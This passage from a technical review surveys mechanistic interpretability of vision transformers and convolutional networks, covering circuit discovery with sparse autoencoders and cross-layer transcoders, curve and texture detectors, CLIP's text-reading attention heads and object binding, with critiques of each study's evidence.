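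Certification took only 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the software computes each image's scores once and reuses them in all 1,000 subsets. This wouldn't work for Vi-CD, because the effect of an edge depends on which edges the search has already removed. Repeating Vi-CD on 1,000 such subsets would require processing about 100 million images per class. Anani and colleagues did certify edges in GPT-2 Small using EAP-IG, so certification with EAP-IG is a more practical starting point for ViTs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a different guarantee, that a circuit agrees with the model across a continuous region of inputs, but Anani and colleagues note that the exact verification it relies on has so far worked only for small models and datasets.

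Certification guarantees that the search makes stable choices, but not that the chosen components recognise the object. Anani and colleagues found that the components they left out often responded to incidental things, such as the wrist in photographs of digital watches. But a component that responds to an incidental cue would pass the test if the cue appeared in nearly every photograph. For example, if almost all the crocodiles in the sample were in water, a channel that responds to water could be certified as part of the crocodile circuit.

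## Building circuits from sparse features

In a circuit of attention heads and MLPs, several features can share an edge. To separate them, researchers build a replacement model, a version of the network in which sparse latents replace some of the activations, and measure how strongly each latent affects later ones. The resulting circuit can link "green" and "round" to "Granny Smith", while a circuit of components could only link, for example, an MLP in layer 3 to the attention in layer 7.

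### The residual replacement model

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K autoencoders on the residual stream of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. In their graph, every latent is a node, and edges run only between neighbouring layers. Each layer also has an error node, which holds whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The latents and the error add up to the original activation, so the model's output changes only when someone removes a node.

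The researchers accepted an autoencoder if its squared error was below 15% of the activation's squared length. This limit is more lenient than requiring an explained variance of 85%, because explained variance divides the squared error by the variation around the average activation, which is smaller than the squared length.

To score the edge from an upstream latent u to a downstream latent d, they use attribution patching:

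importance of u → d = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the target class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the latent's median activation over the dataset. Suppose a "green" latent has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. If each unit of its activation raises a "green fruit" latent by 0.5, and each unit of the "green fruit" latent raises m by 2, the edge's score is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

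The search starts in the last layer and keeps the k latents with the largest effect on the class. It then works back to the first layer, keeping the k latents in each layer with the strongest edges into those already chosen. Earlier methods for language models ranked each latent by its total effect through all downstream latents, so they could select one that acts mostly through latents outside the circuit.

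#### Making the scores affordable

An image in ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, and each downstream latent has a value on every one of them. Finding the gradient of each value separately takes one backward pass per latent per token. But Kim and colleagues average each latent over tokens, so they need only the total effect. For each downstream latent, the software multiplies its value on token j by that value's effect on the output, g_j = ∂m/∂d_j, and adds up the results:

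S = Σ g_j d_j

It treats each g_j as a constant and runs one backward pass from S to get the combined gradient for every upstream latent on every token. Multiplying these gradients by u − u′ and summing over tokens gives all the edges into d. This Jacobian-vector trick replaces 197 backward passes with one, which explains the reported speed-up of about 200 times. Scoring an image's edges takes a few seconds on one graphics card.

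#### Correcting the gradients

Normalisation steps can make gradients misleading. For example, if a step divides a vector by its length, doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient in the vector's direction is zero. Multiplying the activation by the gradient then gives a contribution of zero, although the whole output came from that vector. Treating the length as a constant fixes this by making the contribution equal to the output.

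*LibraGrad* (2024) introduced a correction of this kind, which prunes and rescales gradient paths so that the contributions and a bias term add up to the output. The correction improved the test scores of activation-times-gradient explanations by 21% to 28% on MLP-Mixer-L, an image model without attention. Kim and colleagues extended the correction to latents and also blocked the gradient through the standard deviation that each autoencoder uses to normalise its input. Their scores leave out the bias term, which reflects interactions between latents.

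### What 6,600 latents respond to

Interpreting a circuit requires interpretable latents. Kim and colleagues hand-labelled 200 latents per layer in all three models, or 6,600 in total. A latent in an early layer may be active on a single patch, so it is hard to interpret from the whole image. The labellers therefore also looked at the patches that activated each latent most, along with class labels and logit-lens readings.

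The researchers compared latents with neurons by mixing 640 such displays per layer and rating them without knowing which was which. They scored a display 1 if it was interpretable, 0.5 if it might be and 0 if it was not. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same task for about two hours each. Both groups rated latents above neurons in every layer, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' expectations. But raters judged only whether a display seemed to have a theme. Predicting a latent's activation on new images would be a stricter test.

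Latents in the middle layers got lower ratings than early or late ones. Some middle-layer latents seemed to represent things that are hard to name, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects in late ones. One first-layer latent responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls entirely within one patch. In layer 5, one latent responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

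Kim and colleagues also found curve detectors, a type of unit already known from convolutional networks. They drew curves at many angles and measured how latents in the supervised ViT's second layer responded. Each detector responded most to one range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

Position detectors respond to a place in the image, whatever it contains. To find them, the researchers measured how much a latent's activity depends on position:

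information = (1/T) Σ [p_t log(p_t / p) + (1 − p_t) log((1 − p_t) / (1 − p))]

T is the number of patches, p_t is how often the latent is active at position t, and p is the average of p_t over all positions. A latent that is equally active at every position scores 0, and the researchers counted latents that scored above 0.05. In early layers the detectors covered particular rows, columns or patches, while deeper ones were more diffuse. Together they covered the whole image.

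The measure favours broad detectors. On a 14 × 14 grid, a latent that is always active on one row and never elsewhere scores 0.26 with natural logarithms, while one that does the same for a single patch scores only 0.03, although it locates a position more precisely. Kim and colleagues found that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, but the cutoff of 0.05 would exclude a perfect single-patch detector.

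### Reading a circuit

With three latents per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple is small enough to read. Up to layer 5, most of its latents respond to green. Latents for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become latents for round fruit by layer 8. A latent that is active only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and dominates the final decision.

Kim and colleagues can also trace what activates a latent by making its activation the target m. For a latent that detects the upper half of a curve, the circuit starts with colour contrasts in layer 0, which feed a line detector in layer 1 and a curve detector in layer 2. For a latent that detects the left side of objects, the circuit combines several position detectors and an error node. The error node's contribution can't be interpreted, because the node holds the part of the activation that the latents don't describe.

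Many strong edges join latents with similar directions, which suggests that the residual stream carries some features forward. Kim and colleagues take other edges as signs that the model combines features. In the apple circuit, two latents in layer 3 have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a latent in layer 4, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62. This is weak evidence of combination, because any two perpendicular directions with those similarities would give about 0.65 when combined in the best proportion. Another latent in layer 3 has a similarity of 0.68 on its own, which is higher than that of the sum.

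### Faithfulness, completeness and causality

To run a circuit alone, the researchers set the latents outside it to their median values. They then compare the class score with that of the full graph G and that of an empty circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. A low value means the model needs the circuit, so the paper reports 1 minus completeness. Both measures depend only on the final output, so a circuit with the wrong internal connections could still score well. Kim and colleagues therefore added a measure called causality. They remove the circuit's latents in one layer and measure the average percentage by which its later latents fall.

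| Circuit | Faithfulness: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP | Causality: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
| Basic method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 46.9% | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Plus selection by edges | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% | 48.6% | 43.4% | 43.0% |
| Plus corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Full method on neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% | – | – | – |

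Correcting the gradients accounts for most of the gain in faithfulness, especially in CLIP. The circuits of latents also do far better than circuits of neurons.

Each figure summarises a curve over many circuit sizes, from no latents to all of them, with values capped between 0 and 1. A figure of 94.1% therefore doesn't mean that the three-latent circuits keep 94% of the class score. The readable circuits are much smaller than most of those tested, so it would be useful to report their faithfulness separately.

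Completeness is a poor measure for comparing the methods because random circuits score 78% to 90%, while the full method scores above 99% on all three models. Removing almost any large set of latents seems to damage the output.

Causality is not enough on its own, because a circuit can have strong internal connections and still account for little of the model's decision. Cross-Layer Attribution, a method for convolutional networks, ranks latents by their effect on other layers. On the supervised ViT, it reached a causality of 57.2%, slightly above the full method's 54.5%, but its faithfulness was only 56.3%.

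### What averaging over tokens discards

Averaging gives each latent one node for the whole image. The circuit can show that "wheel" supports "freight car", but not which patches contain the wheels or whether they are under the container. If a latent raises the class score on some patches and lowers it by the same amount on others, the effects cancel and its edge scores zero. The faithfulness test does not detect this cancellation because it keeps or removes a latent on all tokens at once.

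Losing the CLS token matters more, because every class circuit has to move information from the patches to that token at some point, and an averaged circuit doesn't show where. Kim and colleagues argue that many interactions are redundant because neighbouring patches mostly carry the same features, but they acknowledge that interactions with the CLS token may matter.

### Removing a shortcut

Kim and colleagues used their circuits to find spurious features in seven ImageNet classes, such as the graffiti that often appears in photographs of freight cars. For each class, they traced a circuit from a single image that contained the spurious feature, then picked one latent to remove, such as the one for graffiti in "freight car", eucalyptus in "koala" or a bird feeder in "hummingbird".

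The test measures how well the class score separates images of the real object from images that contain only the spurious feature. It uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Removing one latent per class raised the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904. This is about four fifths of the gain from SpuFix, a method that analyses all of a class's training images and reached 0.917.

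Overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but accuracy on the seven edited classes could have fallen much more. A drop of 0.1 points is 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and those classes have only 350 images between them. Measuring accuracy on those classes separately would show whether they account for the loss. The researchers also chose classes with known shortcuts and picked the latents by hand, so the experiment shows that people can confirm and remove a shortcut they already suspect, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

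### Cross-layer transcoders

A residual-stream latent describes what is present at one point, but not which module put it there. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a sparse code. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version to study language models. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several layers strengthen the same feature in turn, one latent can represent it throughout.

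Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. For each token, with x_i as the input to the MLP in layer i and y_j as the output of the MLP in layer j,

z_i = φ(x_i E_i)

ŷ_j = Σ z_i W_i→j, for i = 1 to j

loss = Σ ‖ŷ_j − y_j‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

E_i is layer i's encoder, φ makes the code sparse, and W_i→j is the decoder from layer i to layer j. The researchers tried three choices of φ. JumpReLU uses the penalty, while ReLU-Top-k and Abs-Top-k keep only 128 latents per token. Abs-Top-k keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, so activations can be negative.

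The number of decoders makes the transcoder large. The first layer has 12 decoders, one for each MLP it can write to, the second has 11, and so on down to 1 for the last, for a total of 78. At an expansion of 16, each layer has 16 × 768 = 12,288 latents, so each decoder has 12,288 × 768, or about 9.4 million, weights. The 78 decoders have about 736 million weights in total, more than eight times as many as CLIP's image encoder. The 12 encoders add another 113 million, which gives the transcoder 15 times as many weights as the MLPs it replaces. Only a small part of the transcoder is active on any token, but a researcher has to train and store all of it.

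Averaged over layers, R² (the share of variance explained) was between 0.85 and 0.95 across the two models, three image datasets and three sparsity functions. On ViT-B/32 with CIFAR-100, the best version exceeded 0.96 in the first and last layers but fell to about 0.86 in layers 7 to 9. ViT-B/16 was usually easier to reconstruct. Chatzoudis and colleagues attribute this to its smaller patches, which each contain less to encode.

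### Chaining the replacements

During training, each encoder receives the original model's activations. In a full replacement model, it receives activations that earlier replacements have altered, so errors can build up. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this by replacing the MLPs in one layer after another and measuring CLIP's accuracy. The table gives their results for ViT-B/32 with ReLU-Top-k.

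| Dataset | Original CLIP | CLS token only, all layers | All tokens, layers 7–11 | All tokens, all layers | All tokens, all layers, per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 62.08% | 51.12% | 53.89% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.36% | 43.10% | 39.12% | 39.54% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 80.44% | 68.90% | 70.10% |

Replacing only the late layers is safe, but replacing all layers for all tokens lowers accuracy by 4 to 12 points, with most of the loss coming from the early patch computations. ViT-B/16 generally does better, though the result depends heavily on the sparsity function. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy fell from 84.34% to 83.12% with JumpReLU and to 70.78% with Abs-Top-k.

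Replacing only the CLS token's MLP outputs barely changes accuracy, but this is a much easier test because the other 49 tokens still go through the original MLPs, and attention keeps bringing their correct information to the CLS token. Accuracy also understates how much the predictions change. On CIFAR-100, replacing the CLS token's MLP outputs in every layer changed 10.4% of the predictions, but about as many became right as became wrong. Replacing the patches' MLP outputs in every layer changed 35.2%.

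Per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, did slightly better when the replacement covered all tokens and layers. They also need far fewer weights, about 226 million at the same expansion. The extra decoders are therefore hard to justify by accuracy, but their purpose is to show how layers contribute to one another.

Chained errors are a problem in language models too. When Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model, the largest one matched the model's next word on only half of the test prompts. To trace a circuit, they build a separate replacement model for each prompt. It adds the reconstruction errors back and freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors, so its output matches the original model's exactly. This doesn't prove that the two models work the same way, so they check each circuit by changing latents and comparing the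 effects.

### Which layers the output draws on

Because the reconstruction is a sum, each earlier layer's share of it is easy to compute. If c_i = z_i W_i→j is the part that comes from layer i, its share is

share = (c_i · ŷ_j) / ‖ŷ_j‖²

The shares add up to 1, and a layer that works against the total gets a negative share. For patch tokens, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that each MLP's output came mainly from latents in its own layer. For the CLS token, the output came from many layers, and some early layers contributed at least as much as the last layer.

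They tested the shares by editing the last MLP's reconstruction in ViT-B/32. On ImageNet-100, removing the layer with the largest share lowered accuracy from 80.54% to 74.94%, while keeping only the four layers with the largest shares left it at 80.56%. The results were less clear on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 61.31% to 59.68% without the top layer and to 59.96% with only the top four. The test lacks a comparison with removing a randomly chosen layer.

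A more serious objection is that a cross-layer transcoder can learn shortcuts that the original network doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network built to check whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so the resulting circuit has one step instead of the network's two.

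The training loss encourages this because it penalizes active latents but adds almost no penalty when an active latent writes to more layers. Experiments in the same work showed signs of the problem in language models. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer circuits came from the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders spread them evenly.

The spread of the CLS token's contributions across layers could therefore come partly from the transcoder. An early layer may seem to contribute because its latents predict a later MLP's output, even if the model computes that output in several steps. The patch results suggest that the transcoder doesn't collapse completely into early layers, since it could also have used them for patches but relied on each patch's own layer. One could test whether the model skips the intermediate steps by replacing an intermediate MLP's output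 for the CLS token in the original model and checking whether the later MLPs' outputs change.

### Circuits from weights and circuits for abstract ideas

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used cross-layer transcoders to find circuits that don't depend on a particular image. They computed the weight between two latents by summing the first latent's decoder directions over the layers in between, then taking the dot product of that sum with the second latent's encoder direction. Latents that are rarely active together can still have a large weight between them, so they multiplied each weight by how often both latents are active together.

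A test of these circuits on 50 ImageNet classes set each class's ten most important upstream latents to their averages. This lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, compared with 48% when latents were chosen by raw weights and 50% when they were chosen by how often they were active together alone. Removing random latents raised accuracy to 66%, so small differences mean little, but the fall to 22% is far larger. The effect was weaker in DINO, where accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

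Chen and colleagues also traced circuits for single images, summing each latent over tokens much as the residual replacement model does. Their transcoder circuits were more faithful and more complete than the circuits they built from sparse autoencoders. This doesn't settle which design is better, because corrected gradients made a large difference to autoencoder circuits in the residual replacement model. A fair comparison would apply the same correction to both designs. The code for these transcoders is public as VisionCLT.

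*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines how CLIP and DINO recognise ideas that have no fixed appearance, such as "angry". Ding, Ma and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and traced circuits on simple icons. Colours and shapes dominated the early layers, and latents for concrete things such as fire came before the abstract idea. For icons with written words, the circuits instead went from visual details to text. Interventions on the intermediate latents confirmed that they affect the result.

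The labels in these circuits are less reliable than the interventions. A latent can only be labeled with something present in the image, so one that responds to both red and circles is labeled "red" on an icon without a circle. This makes each circuit easier to read but hides the fact that some latents respond to several things. The transcoders also keep 1,024 latents active per token, more than the 768 dimensions of the activations they describe.

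### Attention remains unexplained

Neither design fully explains how attention moves information between patches or into the CLS token.

The edges in the residual replacement model include the effect of attention, because the gradients pass through every module between two layers. But an edge from "round fruit" to "Granny Smith" could come from an MLP working within one patch, an attention head moving information between patches, or the residual stream carrying information forward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits capture attention and MLPs only indirectly.

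A cross-layer transcoder decomposes the MLPs but not the attention heads. Its decoders work on one token at a time, so a latent on a patch token can affect the CLS token only through the model's own attention. The weight-based circuits of Chen and colleagues omit that route because their formula contains no attention weights. Chatzoudis and colleagues list adding attention heads as future work.

Per-image circuits can do better if they keep tokens separate. *Circuit Tracing* follows information through the frozen attention weights, which shows what moved between tokens but not why the head attended there. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to Google's Gemma 3 4B, with a separate node for each latent at each position. A ViT-B/16 with 128 active latents per token would have about 25,000 active latents in every layer, so such graphs need heavy pruning to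 be readable.

Sparser attention would make circuits easier to build. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that each token attends to fewer others. A circuit then needed 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the effect between two latents. But the circuit describes the retrained model, which may not compute its answers in the same way as the original.

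## Kinds of circuit found in image models

Studies of image models use "circuit" for findings that explain models in very different amounts of detail. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in 2020 "circuit" meant a set of features and the weighted connections between them, while later papers applied the term to any group of components and some of their connections. A few of the circuits found so far describe a computation step by step. Most identify components whose removal changes the output, which is useful for editing a model but does not explain how those components work.

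### Curves and textures in InceptionV1

In a convolutional network, the weights between neighbouring layers are fairly easy to read. For each pair of neurons, they form a small grid that shows how the earlier neuron's activity at each nearby position affects the later neuron. A researcher who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can use these grids to work out what the later neuron computes, without running any images through the network.

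*Curve Detectors* explains that curves made a good test of this approach because they are only a modest step beyond the edges that most researchers agree networks detect in their first layer, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 builds curve detectors from neurons for lines and edges. They then built a copy by hand, using a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The copy responded to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations much as the natural detectors do. This is a demanding test, because misunderstanding any layer would probably have spoiled the copy. It shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that the natural neurons do nothing else.

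*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of 15 neurons about a third of the way through the network. Each responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. To see how the network builds these detectors, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the incoming weights into a few shared patterns. They found two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine texture and one for smooth texture. Every detector uses the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement.

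For a detector that prefers fine texture on the left, the arrangement amounts to

response = (fine − smooth) on the left + (smooth − fine) on the right

If the left side has a fine texture and the right side is smooth, each with strength 1, the response is 1 + 1 = 2. If both sides have a fine texture, the response is 1 − 1 = 0, so a uniform texture has no effect.

The next layer uses these neurons mainly to find the edges of objects. Eight of the 20 neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to the family detect boundaries of some kind. Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all at 29% to 33% of the network's depth. The evidence for how the detectors work is strong, since the weights match the neurons' responses to synthetic patterns. The evidence for their role in recognising objects comes from the weights alone. Another circuit in the same network has also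 been tested by intervention, and removing its detector for right-facing heads and necks makes the network misclassify animals that face right.

Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and found additional curve detectors that can't be seen by examining single neurons. Some sparse latents in ViTs also detect curves, but nobody has rebuilt one of those by hand. A ViT's weights are also harder to interpret, because the patches that exchange information through attention vary from image to image.

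### Concept circuits from automatic methods

The hand-built approach also produced a circuit for cars. Olah showed how InceptionV1 assembles a car detector from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, by following the largest weights. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, automated the search with Cross-Layer Attribution, the method that later served as a comparison for the residual replacement model. The score for the connection from neuron m to neuron n in the next layer is

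score = average over images of |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

where a_m and a_n are the neurons' activations. A connection therefore scores highly only if m is active on the chosen images and n is sensitive to it. The search picks the k best-connected neurons in each layer, then sweeps back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing. With k = 5 and 100 photographs of cars, it recovered all four neurons of the hand-found circuit, along with others that respond to cars.

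To test whether such circuits matter, Rajaram and colleagues built CatFish, a dataset whose classes combine two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on it and used 25 images to search for each object's circuit. They then cut the connections between the circuit's first two layers and left everything else at its original value. After they cut the sports-car circuit, the network was about equally likely to assign an image of a sports car with a loafer to any of the classes that include a loafer. This is good evidence that the circuit carries the concept of a sports car. However, training on CatFish encourages a network to represent the two objects separately, whereas training on ordinary ImageNet classes doesn't.

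In the same test, cutting the neurons with the largest weights had almost no effect, and cutting the most active neurons had less effect than cutting the circuit. Large weights show what a network could compute, but many of them may play no part in a given decision.

Rajaram and colleagues also used 50 images to find a circuit for written text in CLIP. They tested the model on photographs of traffic lights with the name of the opposite colour written on them, where it had to choose between red and green. Removing the circuit raised accuracy from 3% to 87%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the edited model must still be using the colour of the light. These figures are for the best of three layers.

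Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, look for many small circuits in a single photograph. For a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17, including circuits for sky, flags and a clock. Each search starts from a neuron whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1% for the dataset. A neuron in the next layer joins the circuit if it passes two tests:

- Its activation drops unusually far when the researchers set the earlier neuron to zero.
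- The images that activate it most overlap with those that activate the earlier neuron more than average.

The overlap test is meant to remove connections between neurons that influence each other but respond to unrelated things.

In ResNet-50, removing all the circuits for an image lowered the average class score from 17.17 to 6.41, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 15.66. Across three transformers, removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.57% to 39.72%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 72.76%. Random neurons are a weak comparison because the circuits start from neurons that are unusually active on the image, so removing them should do more damage even if the connections are wrong. Removing the most active neurons, as Rajaram and colleagues did, would be a better control. Removing all the circuits together also can't show that the "clock"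 circuit carries information about clocks.

In one case, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off the circuit whose top images looked like soccer balls raised the score for the correct class. In a separate measure, 33 study participants rated the circuits' relevance to the photograph at 3.65 out of 5 and their variety at 4.0. These ratings help evaluate the circuits' labels but don't test the mechanism.

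### Attention heads that carry written text

The best-tested attention-head circuit in an image model is the one CLIP uses to read text in images. Hufe and colleagues began by training linear probes on the CLS token at each layer to identify either the object in a photograph or the word written on it. Accuracy for the object rose a little with every layer, but accuracy for the word rose sharply only in the second half of the network, to over 99%. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes and MLP steps tended to lower it, so the researchers looked for the mechanism in attention heads.

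Attention heads were scored on how much they attended to text in 10,000 photographs with words added at the bottom. In ViT-B, the few heads with exceptionally high scores were all in the second half of the network, and the probe's accuracy began to climb only after them. In the highest-scoring head, the CLS token attends more to the image patches when the image contains text and more to itself when it doesn't. The head was also more active on some photographs without added text, many of which had watermarks or copyright tags.

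To test the mechanism, Hufe and colleagues fixed the CLS token's attention to itself at a value α in these heads and rescaled its attention to the patches so that it summed to 1 − α. Raising α weakened the attacks, and lowering it strengthened them. This is more specific evidence than an ablation because it shows that the harmful information enters through the heads' attention to patches.

Dyslexify ablates at most 10.1% of the attention heads, removing only their contribution to the CLS token. The table shows accuracy before and after ablation on three sets of attacked images.

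| CLIP model | ImageNet-100 with added text | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' dataset | Ordinary ImageNet-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% → 66.8% | 58.2% → 72.7% | 53.9% → 85.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% → 72.2% | 61.8% → 76.4% | 50.6% → 60.6% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% → 75.3% | 49.1% → 70.9% | 45.6% → 72.2% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% → 68.8% | 55.5% → 71.8% | 57.8% → 67.2% | 82.6% |
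| ViT-bigG | 61.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 69.1% | 48.3% → 68.3% | 84.7% |

Ordinary accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points in every model. The gains on PAINT and on Materzyńska and colleagues' dataset are more convincing than the others because these two sets contain real photographs with text, whereas the researchers chose the heads using ImageNet-100 and its attacked version. For ViT-B, the gains are also larger than those Joseph and colleagues got by removing sparse latents (about 15 points against 4 on PAINT, and 31 against 25 on the other set), although the two studies may have used different CLIP weights. On ViT-L, Dyslexify did better than Defense-Prefix on two of three real-photograph benchmarks but much worse on the third (60.6% against 82.8%).

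Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model that diagnoses skin lesions. Adding text to the images lowered its accuracy by up to 22%, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3%.

The circuit covers only the transfer of text information from patches to the CLS token, and doesn't explain how the model recognises letters. The patches keep their text information, so the defence may not protect systems such as LLaVA that use CLIP's patch tokens.

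### Judging whether two objects match

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied a task that requires judging a relation between objects, and their account is closer to an algorithm. They fine-tuned ViTs to judge whether two simple objects have the same shape and colour. A harder version shows two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does. The fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% accuracy on both tasks.

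Each object fits exactly into one patch or a block of four, depending on the patch size. The researchers therefore know which tokens hold which object, which removes a difficulty of activation patching on photographs.

The attention patterns of CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over 1,000 images, divide into two stages. In roughly the first six layers, object patches attend mostly to patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6. In the harder task, it peaks at layer 5 and is followed by attention between the two pairs of objects. This order matches the steps the task seems to require.

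Interventions gave evidence for both stages. In the early layers, Lepori and colleagues searched for separate subspaces that hold shape and colour. When they copied one object's colour into another object's representation, the model's answer changed as if the second object had the new colour but kept its original shape. This stopped working from layer 5 onwards, presumably because the model had already used the information for the comparison.

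A further test gave both objects invented colours or shapes to see how general the comparison is. The comparison worked well when these were sums of real representations, less well when they were blends of them, and not at all when they were random vectors. The model has therefore not memorised a list of matching pairs, but its comparison still depends on vectors that resemble real representations.

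For the harder task, the researchers trained a linear probe to detect whether a pair matches, then added the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the model classify the pair as different. In later layers, the probe could still read the judgement, but adding the direction no longer changed the answer. Using the probe alone would have placed the mechanism in far too many layers.

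DINO lacked the two stages on the harder task, as did a ViT trained from scratch on the simple one. For models trained from scratch, adding a loss that encouraged either separate shape and colour representations or the right order of attention raised accuracy on the simple task from 76.5% to about 94%. On the harder task, accuracy stayed near chance with either loss alone and reached 94.1% with both. This supports the claim that both stages are needed, but training a model to have a structure can't show that other models use it.

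This is probably the most complete mechanism yet described in a ViT. However, it was found in fine-tuned models, mostly using synthetic images, and the researchers did not establish exactly which heads and MLPs carry out each stage. They used TransformerLens for the direction test and pyvene, another intervention library, for the subspace swaps.

### Which patches belong to the same object

Photographs raise a question that the aligned objects avoid, which is how a model groups patches into objects at all. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe on pairs of patch vectors x and y:

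p(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where σ turns a score into a probability. The matrices W₁ and W₂ project the two vectors into a small space, where the probe takes their dot product. Attention compares queries and keys in much the same way, so a later layer could in principle make the same comparison.

The probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a supervised ViT, 82.9% on CLIP and 76.3% on MAE, an image model trained to reconstruct hidden pixels. Always answering "different" gives 72.6%. The four models have similar architectures, so the differences in accuracy probably come from training. In an image with several red cars, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished one car from another, while its later layers increasingly grouped the cars together.

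The causal evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the activation that the probe uses among the patches of layer 18. This lowered a standard overlap score for outlining individual objects from 35.14% to 28.19% and raised DINO's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. Giving all patches of an object their average binding vector raised the overlap score to 37.02%. But shuffling almost any part of the activation might do harm, and the experiment didn't include an equally large shuffle of another part for comparison. The probe's score also correlated only modestly with attention weights, at 0.16 to 0.20. Li and colleagues describe the signal as guiding attention in the abstract, but they acknowledge in the limitations section that they don't establish a causal link with performance on other tasks.

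Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, questions what the probe detects. The probability that it links two patches of one object falls with the distance d between them, approximately as

P = a · e^(−d/λ) + c

On COCO, a dataset of photographs with object outlines, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3, and the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On another dataset, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches but 61.6% within objects of more than 64 patches. Some decline is unsurprising because nearby patches tend to look alike.

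The probe also confused two objects of the same class more often than objects of different classes, by 12 to 13 points. Plain cosine similarity gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points, which suggests that the probe detects class information beyond resemblance. Singal interprets the signal as local similarity combined with weaker class information. This fits the results better than a separate label for each object, which should work equally well at any distance. Both studies find object binding in the models' representations, but neither has yet identified the circuit of heads or MLPs that produces it.

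### High-norm tokens and the neurons that create them

Some patches in large ViTs have vectors far longer than the rest, and these outliers make attention maps noisy. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) added register tokens during training, which removed the outliers from the output of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised ViT DeiT-III. This suggests that the models need somewhere to store information that doesn't belong to any patch, and that without registers they store it in certain patches.

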